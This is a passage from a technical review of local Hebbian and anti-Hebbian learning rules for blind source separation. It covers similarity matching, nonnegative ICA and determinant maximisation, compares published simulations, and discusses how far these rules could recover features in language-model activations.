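Each entry of Q is the average product of two neurons' activities, so the connection between those neurons can learn it locally. The network also doesn't have to invert Q explicitly. If a second set of activities v keeps changing in proportion to u − Qv, it settles at v = Q⁻¹u. The local product vᵢxⱼ then averages to the required entry of the inverse. This only works if v has time to settle for each sample and the lateral connections adapt quickly enough as W changes. If Q lags behind W, the update no longer follows the gradient of the objective.

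Neither rule is guaranteed to recover the sources in general. Földiák designed his network by hand and tested it on images of overlapping horizontal and vertical bars. These images do not fit the model x = As, because a pixel where two bars cross is no brighter than the rest of either bar. Bahroun and colleagues describe both rules as ad hoc and limited to sources whose kurtosis values are either all above or all below that of a Gaussian. Networks for PCA had a similar problem. In *Optimization theory of Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks for PCA and whitening* (2015), Pehlevan and Chklovskii note that Oja's rule for one neuron is local and follows from an objective, but that for several neurons, researchers mostly either postulated a local rule without an objective or derived a non-local rule from one.

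### Fourth-order blind identification

Bahroun and colleagues therefore start from a batch method with a known solution and look for a local network that computes it. The method is fourth-order blind identification, which Jean-François Cardoso proposed in 1989. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the data: h = C^(−1/2)x.
2. Multiply each whitened sample by its own length: z = |h|h.
3. Find the eigenvectors of ⟨zzᵀ⟩ and project h onto them.

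After step 1, every direction has the same variance. Step 2 gives more weight to samples with large norm, so directions with heavy tails gain more variance than directions with flat distributions and can be separated from them in step 3.

The eigenvalues can be worked out exactly. Whitening leaves only a rotation between h and the unit-variance sources, so |h| = |s|. In source coordinates, the entries of ⟨zzᵀ⟩ are therefore ⟨|s|²sᵢsⱼ⟩. For i ≠ j these are zero, because the sources are independent and have mean zero. Writing κᵢ for the excess kurtosis of source i, the diagonal entries are

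⟨|s|²sᵢ²⟩ = ⟨sᵢ⁴⟩ + Σₖ≠ᵢ ⟨sₖ²⟩⟨sᵢ²⟩ = (κᵢ + 3) + (d − 1) = κᵢ + d + 2

So each source direction is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue νᵢ = κᵢ + d + 2. With two sources, the eigenvalue is 7 for the Laplace source and 2.8 for the uniform one.

In the 45-degree mixture, x₁ and x₂ are already white, so step 1 changes nothing. The matrix ⟨zzᵀ⟩ has 4.9 on the diagonal and 2.1 off the diagonal. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 7, and (−1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2.8. Projecting onto them gives (x₁ + x₂)/√2 = s₁ and (x₂ − x₁)/√2 = s₂. Unlike FastICA, the method needs no starting guess and cannot get stuck in a local optimum.

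Neurons that received z as input could find the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix with Oja's rule, but the final outputs are projections of h, not of z. A second layer could compute these outputs only if it had an exact copy of the first layer's weights, and Bahroun and colleagues found that avoiding the copy would require a non-local update.

### Similarity matching

They got around this with similarity matching, a framework in which similar inputs should produce similar outputs. The similarity of two samples is their inner product. If the columns of X are T input samples and those of Y are the corresponding outputs, the basic objective is

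min over Y of ‖XᵀX − YᵀY‖²

where the squared norm adds up the squared mismatches over all pairs of samples. As Pehlevan and Chklovskii explain, the best outputs are projections of the data onto its leading principal components, but only up to a rotation. For any rotation R, (RY)ᵀ(RY) = YᵀY, so rotating the outputs does not change their similarities. To obtain the principal components themselves, they add a penalty on correlations between outputs.

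That penalty wouldn't help with ICA, because every rotation of white outputs is uncorrelated. Bahroun and colleagues instead give each output a different positive weight λᵢ² and change the measure of similarity on the input side:

min over Y of ‖Hᵀ⟨zzᵀ⟩⁻¹H − YᵀΛ²Y‖², subject to YYᵀ/T = I

Here H contains the whitened samples and Λ² is the diagonal matrix of the weights. In terms of the sources, the input similarity of samples t and t′ is the sum of sᵢ(t)sᵢ(t′)/νᵢ. Their output similarity is the sum of λᵢ²yᵢ(t)yᵢ(t′). In both sums, each term has a different weight, which fixes the rotation.

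For white outputs, minimising the mismatch is the same as maximising

F = Σᵢ λᵢ² Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ²/νⱼ

where Kᵢⱼ is the weight of source j in output i. Take λ₁² = 2 and λ₂² = 1 in the two-source example. If output 1 carries the uniform source and output 2 the Laplace source, F is 0.86. It is 0.75 if both outputs are equal mixtures, and 0.64 if the sources are the other way round. The optimum therefore assigns the source with the lowest kurtosis to the output with the largest weight. If both weights were 1, F would be 0.50 for every rotation, and the objective could not distinguish the sources from their mixtures.

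Under the recovery theorem, the global optimum of the objective equals the sources, up to order and sign, if the sources are independent and have mean zero, unit variance and distinct kurtosis. The theorem applies to the batch problem and does not prove that a network updating its weights after each sample will reach that optimum.

### The updates of the 2021 network

The objective compares every sample with every other, which an online network can't do. Bahroun and colleagues introduce two matrices, W and M, that summarise the earlier samples, and rewrite the problem as

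min over W, max over M, min over Y of Tr(−2XᵀWᵀY + YᵀMY)/T + Tr(WGWᵀΛ⁻² − M)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and G = ⟨|h|²xxᵀ⟩. The terms in M add up to Tr[M(YYᵀ/T − I)]. Maximising over M makes this arbitrarily large unless YYᵀ/T = I, so M enforces the constraint that the outputs be white. The best W for given outputs is Λ²(YXᵀ/T)G⁻¹, and inserting it restores the original objective. With W and M fixed, the cost is a sum of separate terms for each sample, so the network can compute one output at a time.

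To estimate G without a whitening step, the network replaces |h|² with |y|², the total squared activity of its outputs. The two are equal if the outputs are a rotation of the whitened data. Early in learning they usually differ, and the replacement is only an approximation.

For each sample, the input connections first produce a signal cᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ in a separate compartment of neuron i, corresponding to the dendrite of a biological neuron. The outputs then change in proportion to c − My until they settle at y = M⁻¹c. Finally, the connections change by

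ΔWᵢⱼ = 2η(yᵢ − |y|²cᵢ/λᵢ²)xⱼ

ΔMᵢⱼ = (η/τ)(yᵢyⱼ − δᵢⱼ)

where τ sets the relative speed of the two updates and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Since M enters the output dynamics with a minus sign, the lateral update is anti-Hebbian. Both updates are local. The input connection uses its own input, two signals within neuron i, a constant and the global signal |y|², while the lateral connection uses only the two outputs it joins.

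Once the network has separated the sources, the average change in W is zero only if M is diagonal with entries λᵢ²/νᵢ. The outputs then no longer inhibit one another, apart from small fluctuations as new samples arrive. Since cᵢ = Mᵢᵢyᵢ, the input update becomes

ΔWᵢⱼ = 2η(1 − |y|²/νᵢ)yᵢxⱼ

This is a gated Hebbian rule, like the error-gated one, but each neuron has its own threshold νᵢ. Suppose that the Laplace source has the value 2 and the uniform source the value 1, so that |y|² = 5. The neuron for the Laplace source has a threshold of 7, so its factor is 0.29 and its learning is Hebbian. The neuron for the uniform source has a threshold of 2.8 and a factor of −0.79, so the same sample triggers anti-Hebbian learning there. In the error-gated rule, a single factor would have the same sign for both neurons. (Bahroun and colleagues give a simplified version with λᵢ² as the threshold. It assumes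 that M is close to the identity, which is accurate only if the chosen λᵢ² is close to νᵢ.)

The network therefore handles mixtures of super-Gaussian and sub-Gaussian sources and needs no whitening beforehand. However, it requires more communication, because it uses lateral connections as well as a global signal, and the outputs must settle before each update.

### Equal and nearly equal kurtosis

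If two sources have the same kurtosis, they have the same eigenvalue, and any rotation of their two directions gives equally valid eigenvectors. The network can still separate these two sources from the others, but not from each other.

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause almost the same problem, because ⟨zzᵀ⟩ has to be estimated from samples. Suppose that the entry linking two sources comes out as e instead of zero, while the diagonal entries are exact. The eigenvectors of this pair then rotate away from the sources by an angle θ given by

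tan 2θ = 2e/(κ₁ − κ₂)

For e = 0.1, the result is:

| Difference in kurtosis | Rotation away from the sources |
|---|---|
| 4.2 (Laplace and uniform) | 1.4° |
| 1.0 | 5.7° |
| 0.1 | 31.7° |
| 0 | 45° |

Near-ties are hard to avoid when there are many sources. If a source like the sparse one in the background section is active on a fraction p of tokens, its excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3. If 1,000 such features are active on between 1% and 10% of tokens, their kurtoses lie between 7 and 97, so neighbouring values are on average 0.09 apart. Even an error of 0.1 would mix many neighbours thoroughly.

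Small gaps also make online learning slow. For two outputs, separating the sources improves F in proportion to (λ₁² − λ₂²)(1/ν₁ − 1/ν₂). Since νᵢ includes the number of dimensions d, the second factor shrinks as d grows. With d = 1,000, a Laplace source has an eigenvalue of 1,005 and a uniform source has one of 1,000.8, a difference of 0.4%. The user must also choose 1,000 different weights λᵢ², and any two that are close together slow learning further.

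The proofs for the error-gated rule assume that all sources have the same distribution, which is the case where fourth-order blind identification fails completely. A language model probably contains some groups of features with similar sparsity and other features with very different sparsity. If so, neither set of assumptions fits the whole model.

Bahroun and colleagues suggest weighting the samples by a different function of their length. This could separate sources that have equal kurtosis but differ in some other even-order average, and a function that grows more slowly would also make the method less sensitive to outliers. Both changes would leave the connections as they are and keep the updates local. But if two sources have identical distributions, exchanging them leaves every such average unchanged, so no weighting by length can separate them. JADE, a batch algorithm, handles ties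 by jointly diagonalising several fourth-order matrices. The neural version that Bahroun and colleagues cite uses non-local Oja-type rules.

### Nonnegative sources

Another way to fix the rotation is to require that the sources are never negative, as nonnegative ICA does. *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017) builds on a theorem that Mark Plumbley proved in 2002. The theorem assumes that the sources s are independent and nonnegative, and that each takes values arbitrarily close to zero with positive probability. Under these assumptions, if R is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, then the outputs y = Rs are always nonnegative only if R just reorders the sources.

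If R had a negative entry Rᵢⱼ, then yᵢ would be negative whenever source j was well above zero and all the others were close to zero. The sources sometimes take such values, and yᵢ cannot be negative, so R has no negative entries. The rows of R are also orthogonal, and two rows without negative entries can be orthogonal only if they are never non-zero in the same column. Each row therefore has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1.

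This argument does not involve kurtosis, so the sources may all have the same distribution. The mixing matrix may have negative entries. The data must be whitened without subtracting their mean, because subtracting it would make some source values negative.

Pehlevan and colleagues use one layer of neurons for whitening and a second for the rotation. The second layer solves

min over Y ≥ 0 of ‖HᵀH − YᵀY‖²

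This is the basic similarity-matching objective with a nonnegativity constraint, which does the job that the unequal weights λᵢ² do in the 2021 network. Whitening makes HᵀH equal to SᵀS, where S contains the source samples, so the true sources achieve a cost of zero. For each sample, the neurons repeatedly set

yᵢ = max(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼyⱼ, 0)

until the outputs stop changing. The connections then change by

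ΔWᵢⱼ = (yᵢhⱼ − yᵢ²Wᵢⱼ)/Dᵢ

ΔMᵢⱼ = (yᵢyⱼ − yᵢ²Mᵢⱼ)/Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is the running sum of yᵢ². Both have the form of Oja's single-neuron rule, with a step size that shrinks as the neuron accumulates activity. Neither needs a global signal. In the whitening layer, the exact update for the running mean contains a non-local term, which Pehlevan and colleagues drop because it becomes small as learning slows down.

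They prove that the separated sources are a stationary state of the second layer, with lateral weights Mᵢⱼ = ⟨sᵢ⟩⟨sⱼ⟩/⟨sᵢ²⟩. These weights are nonzero because nonnegative sources have positive means. For independent features of equal strength that are each active on 1% of tokens, every lateral weight would be 0.01. The proof does not show that the network reaches this state. For a finite set of samples, it is hard to establish even that the best solution is unique. Uniqueness requires each source to be exactly zero in at least one sample, but checking the known sufficient conditions is usually NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

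Lipshutz, Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2022), in *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis*, combine whitening and rotation in one layer. One of their two networks adds a nonnegativity constraint to the whitening layer and keeps its interneurons, the extra neurons that carry inhibition between outputs. The other moves the whitening into the similarity-matching objective, which becomes

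min over Y ≥ 0 of ‖YᵀY − XᵀC⁻¹X‖²

when there are as many observations as sources. The neurons have two compartments, as in the 2021 network, and the updates are

ΔWᵢⱼ = 2η[yᵢxⱼ − (cᵢ − c̄ᵢ)(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)]

ΔMᵢⱼ = (η/τ)(yᵢyⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)

where bars denote running means. This network uses a third as many neurons as the two-layer one, and the version with interneurons uses two-thirds. Lipshutz and colleagues prove no convergence guarantee for either. They note that such guarantees are hard to obtain for any method that minimises over some variables while maximising over others, and that the sudden cut-off at zero makes the problem harder still.

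Nonnegativity is a natural assumption for language models, since the sparse autoencoders described in the background section also use nonnegative feature strengths. Two other requirements are more doubtful. The first is that the data have no constant offset. Many layers add a bias vector, which would give x = As + b. Whitening that keeps the mean would also keep this offset, and the true sources might then no longer be a nonnegative rotation of the whitened data. The second is that the sources are uncorrelated, which the similarity-matching argument requires, although it does not need full independence.

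### Determinant maximisation for correlated sources

Determinant maximisation assumes that the source vector always stays within a known region, or domain, and looks for outputs that spread out as much as possible within it. It does not even require the sources to be uncorrelated. It measures the spread of the outputs by the determinant of their covariance matrix, which is proportional to the squared volume of an ellipsoid fitted to them.

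To see why correlation need not matter, write the outputs as y = Ks, where K = WA. Their covariance matrix is KCₛKᵀ, where Cₛ is the covariance matrix of the sources, so

det(KCₛKᵀ) = det(K)² det(Cₛ)

The correlations between sources affect only det(Cₛ), which W can't change. The task is therefore to make |det K| as large as possible while keeping every output within the domain.

Suppose that each source lies between −1 and 1 and that the samples reach every corner of this box. The outputs stay in the box only if the absolute values in each row of K add up to at most 1, so each row has length at most 1. The determinant can't exceed the product of the row lengths. It reaches 1 only if each row has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, in which case each output is one source, up to sign. A 45-degree mixture of two sources has to shrink to fit into the box. Its rows are (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5,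 0.5), and its determinant is 0.5.

The samples must be sufficiently scattered, though they need not reach every corner of the domain. In *Normative Networks for Source Separation via Local Plasticity and Dendritic Computation*, Bozkurt, Gorguner and colleagues (2026) require the smallest convex region around the samples to capture the shape of the domain better than the best ellipsoid does. Very strong correlations can violate this condition by leaving large parts of the domain empty. Besides the box, their method covers a box limited to nonnegative values, the domain where absolute values add up to at most 1, the nonnegative part of that domain, and the domain where nonnegative values add up to exactly 1. The method needs at least as many observations as sources, so it cannot handle superposition.

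An online network for this problem usually minimises −log det(C + εI), where C is now the covariance matrix of the outputs and ε is a small constant. The gradient contains the inverse of C + εI. An earlier network, online CorInfoMax, stores a similar inverse, P, in its lateral connections. For each sample, P changes in proportion to

(Py)(Py)ᵀ

plus a rescaling. The connection between outputs 1 and 2 therefore needs the first two entries of Py, and each of these is a sum over all the outputs. This is the non-local step that Predictive Entropy Maximization removes.

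### Predictive Entropy Maximization

Bozkurt and colleagues replace the log-determinant with an approximation that contains no inverse. Let vᵢ be the variance of output i and cᵢⱼ the covariance of outputs i and j. Expanding the log-determinant to second order in the covariances, and adding a term that keeps the outputs close to a linear function of the input, gives the objective

J = −Σᵢ log(vᵢ + ε) + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ cᵢⱼ²/[(vᵢ + ε)(vⱼ + ε)] + γ|y − Wx|²

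The first term favours outputs with large variances, and the second penalises correlations between them. The second term does not force the correlations to zero, because correlated outputs can still minimise the whole objective if they spread further within the domain.

For each sample, the network adjusts its outputs before it changes any weights. With ȳₖ as the output's departure from its running mean, output k moves in the direction

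ȳₖ/(vₖ + ε) − Σⱼ≠ₖ cₖⱼȳⱼ/[(vₖ + ε)(vⱼ + ε)] − γ(yₖ − Σₗ Wₖₗxₗ)

The first term pushes the output away from its mean, the sum is lateral inhibition, and the last term pulls the output towards the value predicted from the input. After each step, the network moves any output that has left the domain back into it. For the box, it clips each value to the range from −1 to 1. For the sparse domain, a shared inhibitory unit raises a common threshold whenever the absolute values of the outputs add up to more than 1, so this version also uses a global signal.

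When the outputs have settled, the parameters change by

ΔWₖₗ = α(yₖ − Σⱼ Wₖⱼxⱼ)xₗ

cᵢⱼ ← ρcᵢⱼ + (1 − ρ)ȳᵢȳⱼ

vᵢ ← ρvᵢ + (1 − ρ)ȳᵢ²

where α is a step size and ρ, slightly below 1, determines how fast old samples fade. The update for W multiplies the input by the neuron's own prediction error. The lateral weight cᵢⱼ depends only on the two outputs it connects, and its update is anti-Hebbian.

Two details qualify the claim of locality. First, the inhibition that neuron k receives from neuron j is divided by both neurons' variances, and it is unclear how a single connection would obtain them. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore also propose an unnormalised version that replaces this division with one constant. Second, they omit a term from the exact gradient that is quadratic in the covariances. They prove that the simplified update direction still lowers the objective as long as the omitted term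 is smaller than the terms they keep.

The log-determinant approximation has an explicit error bound. Let B be the matrix with zeros on its diagonal and cᵢⱼ/√[(vᵢ + ε)(vⱼ + ε)] elsewhere, which is essentially the table of correlations between outputs. The error is at most

‖B‖F² ‖B‖₂ / [3(1 + b)]

where ‖B‖F² is the sum of the squared entries, ‖B‖₂ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute terms and b is the smallest eigenvalue. For two outputs with correlation r, and ignoring ε, the exact penalty for correlation is −log(1 − r²), and the approximation replaces it with r²:

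| Correlation r | Exact penalty | Approximate penalty | Error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.00005 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 1.661 | 0.810 | 0.851 | 4.86 |

With many outputs, the approximation fails at much weaker correlations. Suppose 1,000 outputs have unit variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.05. The exact penalty is about 47, but the approximate one is about 1,249. The approximation also moves the outputs in the wrong direction. When they all rise together, the exact gradient of the log-determinant pushes them slightly further from their means, with a factor of 0.02, while the approximate gradient pulls them back with a factor of −49. The network would then suppress variation that the true sources share, although handling correlated sources is the main reason to use determinant maximisation. Whether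 this happens in a language model depends on how the correlations between its features are arranged. Correlations confined to small groups would do much less harm than a weak correlation common to all features, such as a tendency for many of them to be more active in certain kinds of text.

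## Simulations in which the true sources are known

Most of the proofs for local rules describe what happens close to a solution, or the best answer for a stored batch of data. They don't show that a network starting from arbitrary weights will reach a solution by learning from one sample at a time. Simulations can test whether it does. The experimenter generates the sources, mixes them with a known matrix A and runs the rule on the mixtures alone. Afterwards, the matrix K = WA shows how much of each source ended up in each output. Separation has succeeded if every output carries a single source.

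### Six rules on two sources

Isomura and Toyoizumi ran six online rules on the same mixtures of two sources. Bell and Sejnowski's rule and Amari's are non-local. The error-gated rule, Linsker's and Földiák's are local. The sixth, by Andrzej Cichocki and colleagues, is Amari's rule without its final factor W:

ΔW = η[I − g(y)yᵀ]

This is local only if lateral connections tell each output neuron what the others are doing.

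In the first test, both sources had Laplace distributions and A was a rotation by 30 degrees, so the inputs were already white. In the second, both sources were uniform and A had ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, which gives the two inputs a correlation of 0.8. Each simulation ran for 2 million time steps. The standard starting weights were −1.5 times the identity matrix I in the first test and −2.2 times I in the second. When a rule failed from these weights, Isomura and Toyoizumi looked for other starting weights from which it would work.

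| Rule | Rotation, Laplace sources | Correlated inputs, uniform sources |
|---|---|---|
| Error-gated | Separated | Separated |
| Amari; Bell and Sejnowski | Separated | Separated |
| Cichocki | Failed from −1.5I, separated from 1.5I | Failed from −2.2I, separated from −0.8I |
| Linsker | Failed from −1.5I, separated from −0.8I | Failed from −2.2I, separated from −0.8I |
| Földiák | Failed from −1.5I, separated from 1.5A | Failed |

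Cichocki's rule can fail even with a single neuron and one Laplace source. If y = Ws, the average of g(y)y is |W|, so W changes in proportion to 1 − |W|. From W = 1.5, the weight falls to the correct value of 1. From W = −0.8, it rises through zero and also ends at 1. But from W = −1.5, it falls without limit. Amari's extra factor W reverses the sign of the update when W is negative, so the weight goes to −1 instead, which is an equally good solution.

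Linsker's rule has a different problem. Its auxiliary activities must settle before the input changes, but in these simulations the sources changed only five times more slowly than the neurons. Weights that began too large grew without limit, and weights that began too small shrank to zero. A program can avoid this by letting the activities settle fully for each sample before moving on to the next, so the failure matters more for brains and analogue chips than for using the rule on stored or streamed activations.

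Földiák's rule has stable false solutions for Laplace sources, and it has no separating solution when the mixing matrix A is not proportional to a rotation. Whitening the inputs first would remove the second problem but not the first.

Running the error-gated rule from a few starting points can't rule out false solutions. For the rotation test, Isomura and Toyoizumi therefore also mapped the average update at 3,600 settings of the weights, covering rotations of W at many scales. Under both the error-gated rule and Amari's, the only stable points on the map were the four separating solutions. This is good evidence against false solutions with two Laplace sources, although the map leaves out any W that is not a scaled rotation. Supplementary simulations varied the mixing matrix, the number of sources and the assumed source distribution, and the error-gated rule always reached a separating solution.

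The error-gated rule also took little computation. It updated the weights once every 100 time steps, or 20,000 times in total, whereas Linsker's rule needed an update every 10 steps and Földiák's needed one at every step. But the comparison suited the error-gated rule because the two sources always had the same distribution, as its proofs assume. Neither test mixed a super-Gaussian source with a sub-Gaussian one.

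### More neurons than sources

A further test used the same rules with 32 inputs and 32 output neurons but only two Laplace sources. The mixing matrix was a stack of 16 random rotations, each producing two of the inputs. After 4 million time steps, each neuron trained with the error-gated rule responded to only one of the two sources. Neurons trained with the other rules, including Amari's, still responded to mixtures. In another run, the number of sources changed every million steps, and the 32 neurons reorganised themselves each time.

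Isomura and Toyoizumi call this the undercomplete condition, meaning that there are more neurons than sources. Superposition is the opposite case, usually called overcomplete. In the undercomplete test, all the inputs lie in a two-dimensional plane within a 32-dimensional space, so the mixing loses no information and a linear map can recover every source exactly. The result is therefore no evidence that the rule works under superposition.

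It also matters less on an ordinary computer than in a brain, because a batch method would first use PCA to find that only two directions carry any variance, discard the other 30, and then separate two sources with two outputs.

### Sources with different distributions

The similarity-matching network of Bahroun and colleagues needs sources with different kurtosis, so their tests complement those of the error-gated rule. They made synthetic mixtures of a square wave, a sine wave, a sawtooth wave and Laplace noise. The first three are sub-Gaussian, with excess kurtosis of −2, −1.5 and −1.2. The recovered signals overlapped the originals almost perfectly.

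They then compared the network with five earlier neural algorithms on three sources at a time. Three were those of Bell and Sejnowski, Amari, and Oja (in the nonlinear version). The other two were the Herault–Jutten network, one of the first for source separation, and EASI, an online method by Jean-François Cardoso and Beate Laheld. They measured the mean squared difference between the true sources and the best-matching outputs.

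| Sources | White inputs | Inputs not white |
|---|---|---|
| Three sub-Gaussian | All six separated the sources; Amari's and Oja's were fastest | Similarity matching and EASI did well |
| Two sub-Gaussian, one super-Gaussian | Similarity matching did well; EASI failed | Similarity matching was among the best; EASI failed |

Bahroun and colleagues say the other algorithms failed on non-white inputs because they need whitening. This is puzzling for Amari's rule, because its progress depends only on K = WA and it worked well on Isomura and Toyoizumi's correlated inputs. But a different mixing matrix changes the starting value of K, so a fixed step size or too few samples may explain the failure better than a need for white data. The comparison clearly shows that the similarity-matching network can separate mixtures of sub-Gaussian and super-Gaussian sources. It doesn't include the error-gated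 rule, so we can't tell from it which of the two local approaches works better on such mixtures.

The network's own performance here may be somewhat better than it would be in a real application, because its output weights appear to come from the true sources, which nobody has in practice. The user must give each output a different weight, and for the four synthetic sources Bahroun and colleagues list 1.0, 1.5, 1.8 and 6.07. Subtracting 3 gives −2, −1.5, −1.2 and 3.07, the excess kurtoses of the square wave, the sine wave, the sawtooth and a sample of Laplace noise. The recovery theorem holds for any distinct positive weights, but how quickly or reliably the online network would learn with badly chosen ones remains open.

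### Images and speech

Natural signals are a harder test because their distributions don't follow a convenient formula. For images, each picture is one source and each pixel position is one sample. Isomura and Toyoizumi mixed three photographs of cats and one image of random noise, each 100 by 100 pixels, into four new images. They then applied the error-gated rule for 20 million steps, each using the four mixed values at one randomly chosen position, so each of the 10,000 positions was used about 2,000 times. The outputs closely resembled the original pictures.

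The rule requires a prior. The researchers tried a Laplace and a uniform distribution, found that the uniform one worked better, and then confirmed from the original pictures that the sources tended to be sub-Gaussian. Choosing between two priors is easy, but a user without the original pictures would need another way to tell which result was better. Anyone repeating the experiment will also find two values for the learning time constant in the paper, 20,000 steps in the main text and 2 million in the methods. With the second value, the whole run lasts only ten time constants.

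The same procedure separated four mixed movies well overall. The sources were mostly sub-Gaussian but occasionally became super-Gaussian, and a small fraction of the weights kept fluctuating. This problem could easily be worse in a language model, because a feature that is rare in most text may be common in one long document.

Bahroun and colleagues tested their network on three greyscale images of 256 by 512 pixels, and on a mixture of a male voice, a female voice and uniform noise. Their main results for these signals come from an offline version of the algorithm, which uses all the data in every update. Only the online version meets the requirements for a local rule. It did nearly as well on the images, but it left some of the noise in one of the two voices.

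If the weights for these tests again reflect the true kurtosis, the three images had excess kurtoses of about −0.5, 0.1 and 3.6. The second image was therefore almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian by this measure, but the network still recovered it. This agrees with the theory, which requires the kurtoses to differ from each other but doesn't require them to differ from zero. The kurtoses of the speech sources were even further apart, at about −1.2, 3.2 and 16.7. A thousand features would have much more closely spaced kurtoses than the sources in either test.

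Bozkurt and colleagues report the most precise results on sound. They mixed three five-second recordings into five channels and repeated the test with 30 random mixing matrices. Before separation, they applied a wavelet transform, which describes a recording as a combination of short bursts at different time scales. Natural sounds have few large wavelet coefficients, so the transform makes the sources sparser. The mixing matrix stays the same because the transform acts along time, while mixing acts across channels.

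They measure success by the signal-to-noise ratio of each recovered source, 10 log₁₀ of the source's power divided by the error's power. At 20 decibels (dB), the error has 1% of the source's power. Their network, Predictive Entropy Maximization, averaged 24.1, 25.1 and 21.5 dB on the three recordings (95% confidence intervals of about ±2 dB). These averages correspond to errors with roughly 0.3% to 0.7% of the source's power.

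### Nonnegative sources

The single-layer networks of Lipshutz and colleagues use fewer neurons but are less accurate. The researchers tested them on mixtures of three sources and of ten, with ten runs for each. Each source was zero half of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and about 3.1. The researchers compared the networks with the two-layer network of Pehlevan and colleagues, which is local, and with Nonnegative PCA, an online algorithm that is not local.

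Both single-layer networks had larger errors than either alternative. Lipshutz and colleagues point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because they whitened the inputs to Nonnegative PCA offline and the two-layer network uses more neurons. The networks also separated three mixed image patches of 252 by 252 pixels. Each patch supplied 63,504 samples, which the networks received five times in different random orders.

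Some implementation details weaken the case that local learning alone produced the results. If an output neuron had never been active, the program reversed the sign of its input weights. In the network with interneurons, it also replaced a neuron's input weights with random ones if they became too small. Every 100 samples it checked the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, and reset to 1 any that fell below 0.01. The other single-layer network had a similar check on its lateral weights.

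A neuron could plausibly reverse its own weights after a long silence, but no individual connection could tell when to correct the singular values, because they depend on the whole matrix. The program also found the outputs for each sample with a standard optimisation routine instead of simulating the neurons settling. Neither shortcut is a problem on a computer, but they suggest that the published learning rules can degenerate if such a network is left running unattended.

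### Correlated and noisy sources

All the tests so far used sources that were at least approximately independent, with little or no noise added to the mixtures. Bozkurt and colleagues varied both the dependence between sources and the amount of noise. Their synthetic tests had five sources and ten mixtures, with 100,000 samples that were each presented to the network once. They averaged the results over 30 runs, each with a new random mixing matrix.

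In the correlation test, every source was uniform between 0 and 1. A parameter ρ, which set the correlation between sources, went from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05, while the noise stayed 30 dB below the signal. The comparison included two methods that rely on independent or uncorrelated sources: a batch version of Bell and Sejnowski's ICA, and nonnegative similarity matching. It also included batch and online versions of CorInfoMax, which maximises the exact determinant-based objective.

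As the correlation ρ rose, the accuracy of ICA and nonnegative similarity matching fell rapidly. Predictive Entropy Maximization lost much less accuracy and clearly outperformed both. The unnormalised version of the new network lost somewhat more. The batch version of CorInfoMax was the most accurate.

The test is harder for ICA than correlation alone would make it. Bozkurt and colleagues created the dependence with a t copula, which links variables while keeping each one's own distribution fixed. They chose four degrees of freedom, so extreme values of different sources tend to occur together even when ρ = 0. The sources were therefore never fully independent, and the experiment combines two violations of independence, correlation and shared extremes. It is still strong evidence that a local rule can work without independent sources, provided that the sources fill a known region well enough.

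This result depends heavily on giving the network the correct region for the sources. Here the experimenters specified that the sources lay between 0 and 1. Bozkurt and colleagues got similar results with four other regions, but they gave the network the correct one each time. Nobody knows the corresponding region for a language model's features.

In the noise test, the sources came from the region where absolute values add up to at most 1, and the noise rose from 30 dB below the signal to 5 dB below it, or about a third of the signal's power. Both versions of the new network performed close to the batch method over the whole range, so replacing the exact objective with a local approximation did little harm to performance in this test.

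Having twice as many mixtures as sources probably helped, since the extra channels let a network average out some of the noise. In tests by Bozkurt and colleagues with five sources and low noise, accuracy improved as the number of mixtures rose from 7 to 13. They did not report this test for five mixtures, the smallest number with which the method could work. They list sensitivity to the number of mixtures and to the algorithm's settings as limitations. For example, the strength of lateral inhibition in the unnormalised network ranged from 10 to 3,200 depending on the region.

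In a separate check with five outputs, the gap between the exact and approximate objectives stayed small and below its theoretical bound for correlations up to 0.5. This is reassuring for five outputs, but it does not address the harder case of 1,000 weakly correlated outputs.

### The distance to a language model

These experiments are useful mainly because the sources are known, so researchers can tell when a rule has converged to the wrong answer, as several did. For a language model there is no list of true sources, so researchers have to judge a component indirectly, for example by whether the text that activates it has a recognisable theme.

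One experiment by Bozkurt and colleagues already resembles this situation. They trained a network with 144 outputs on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. It learned filters for short edges at particular positions and angles, like those found by sparse coding and in cells of the visual cortex. This is encouraging, but nobody can say what percentage of the "true" sources the network recovered.

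The tests with known sources are much smaller. Apart from the supplementary runs of the error-gated rule, the largest had ten sources. After whitening, ten sources leave 45 unknown angles, compared with about half a million for a thousand sources. The number of samples a method needs also grows with dimension, so success with ten sources doesn't imply success with a thousand.

Most tests also used sources far less heavy-tailed than sparse features would be, even when the experimenters called those sources sparse. The values below follow from the distributions used, except the speech value, which is the one inferred from the network's weights.

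| Source | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Square wave | −2.0 |
| Uniform source | −1.2 |
| Nonnegative source that is zero half of the time | −0.6 |
| One of five sources whose absolute values add up to at most 1 | 0.5 |
| Laplace source | 3.0 |
| More heavy-tailed of the two voices | 16.7 |
| Feature active on 1% of tokens, with equal positive and negative values | 97 |

Heavy-tailed sources suit ICA in principle, but they make individual updates more erratic. An online rule that works on uniform sources with a given step size may behave quite differently when a source is absent from most samples and large in a few.

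Tuning is another difference. Bahroun and colleagues searched over 12 learning rates and eight ratios between the two kinds of update, and Lipshutz and colleagues searched over 30 learning-rate schedules, or 300 combinations for the network with an extra parameter. Both report the best settings, which are easy to identify when the sources are known. On activations, a user would have to choose settings by a substitute measure, such as how non-Gaussian the outputs are, and the simulations don't show how much accuracy would be lost.

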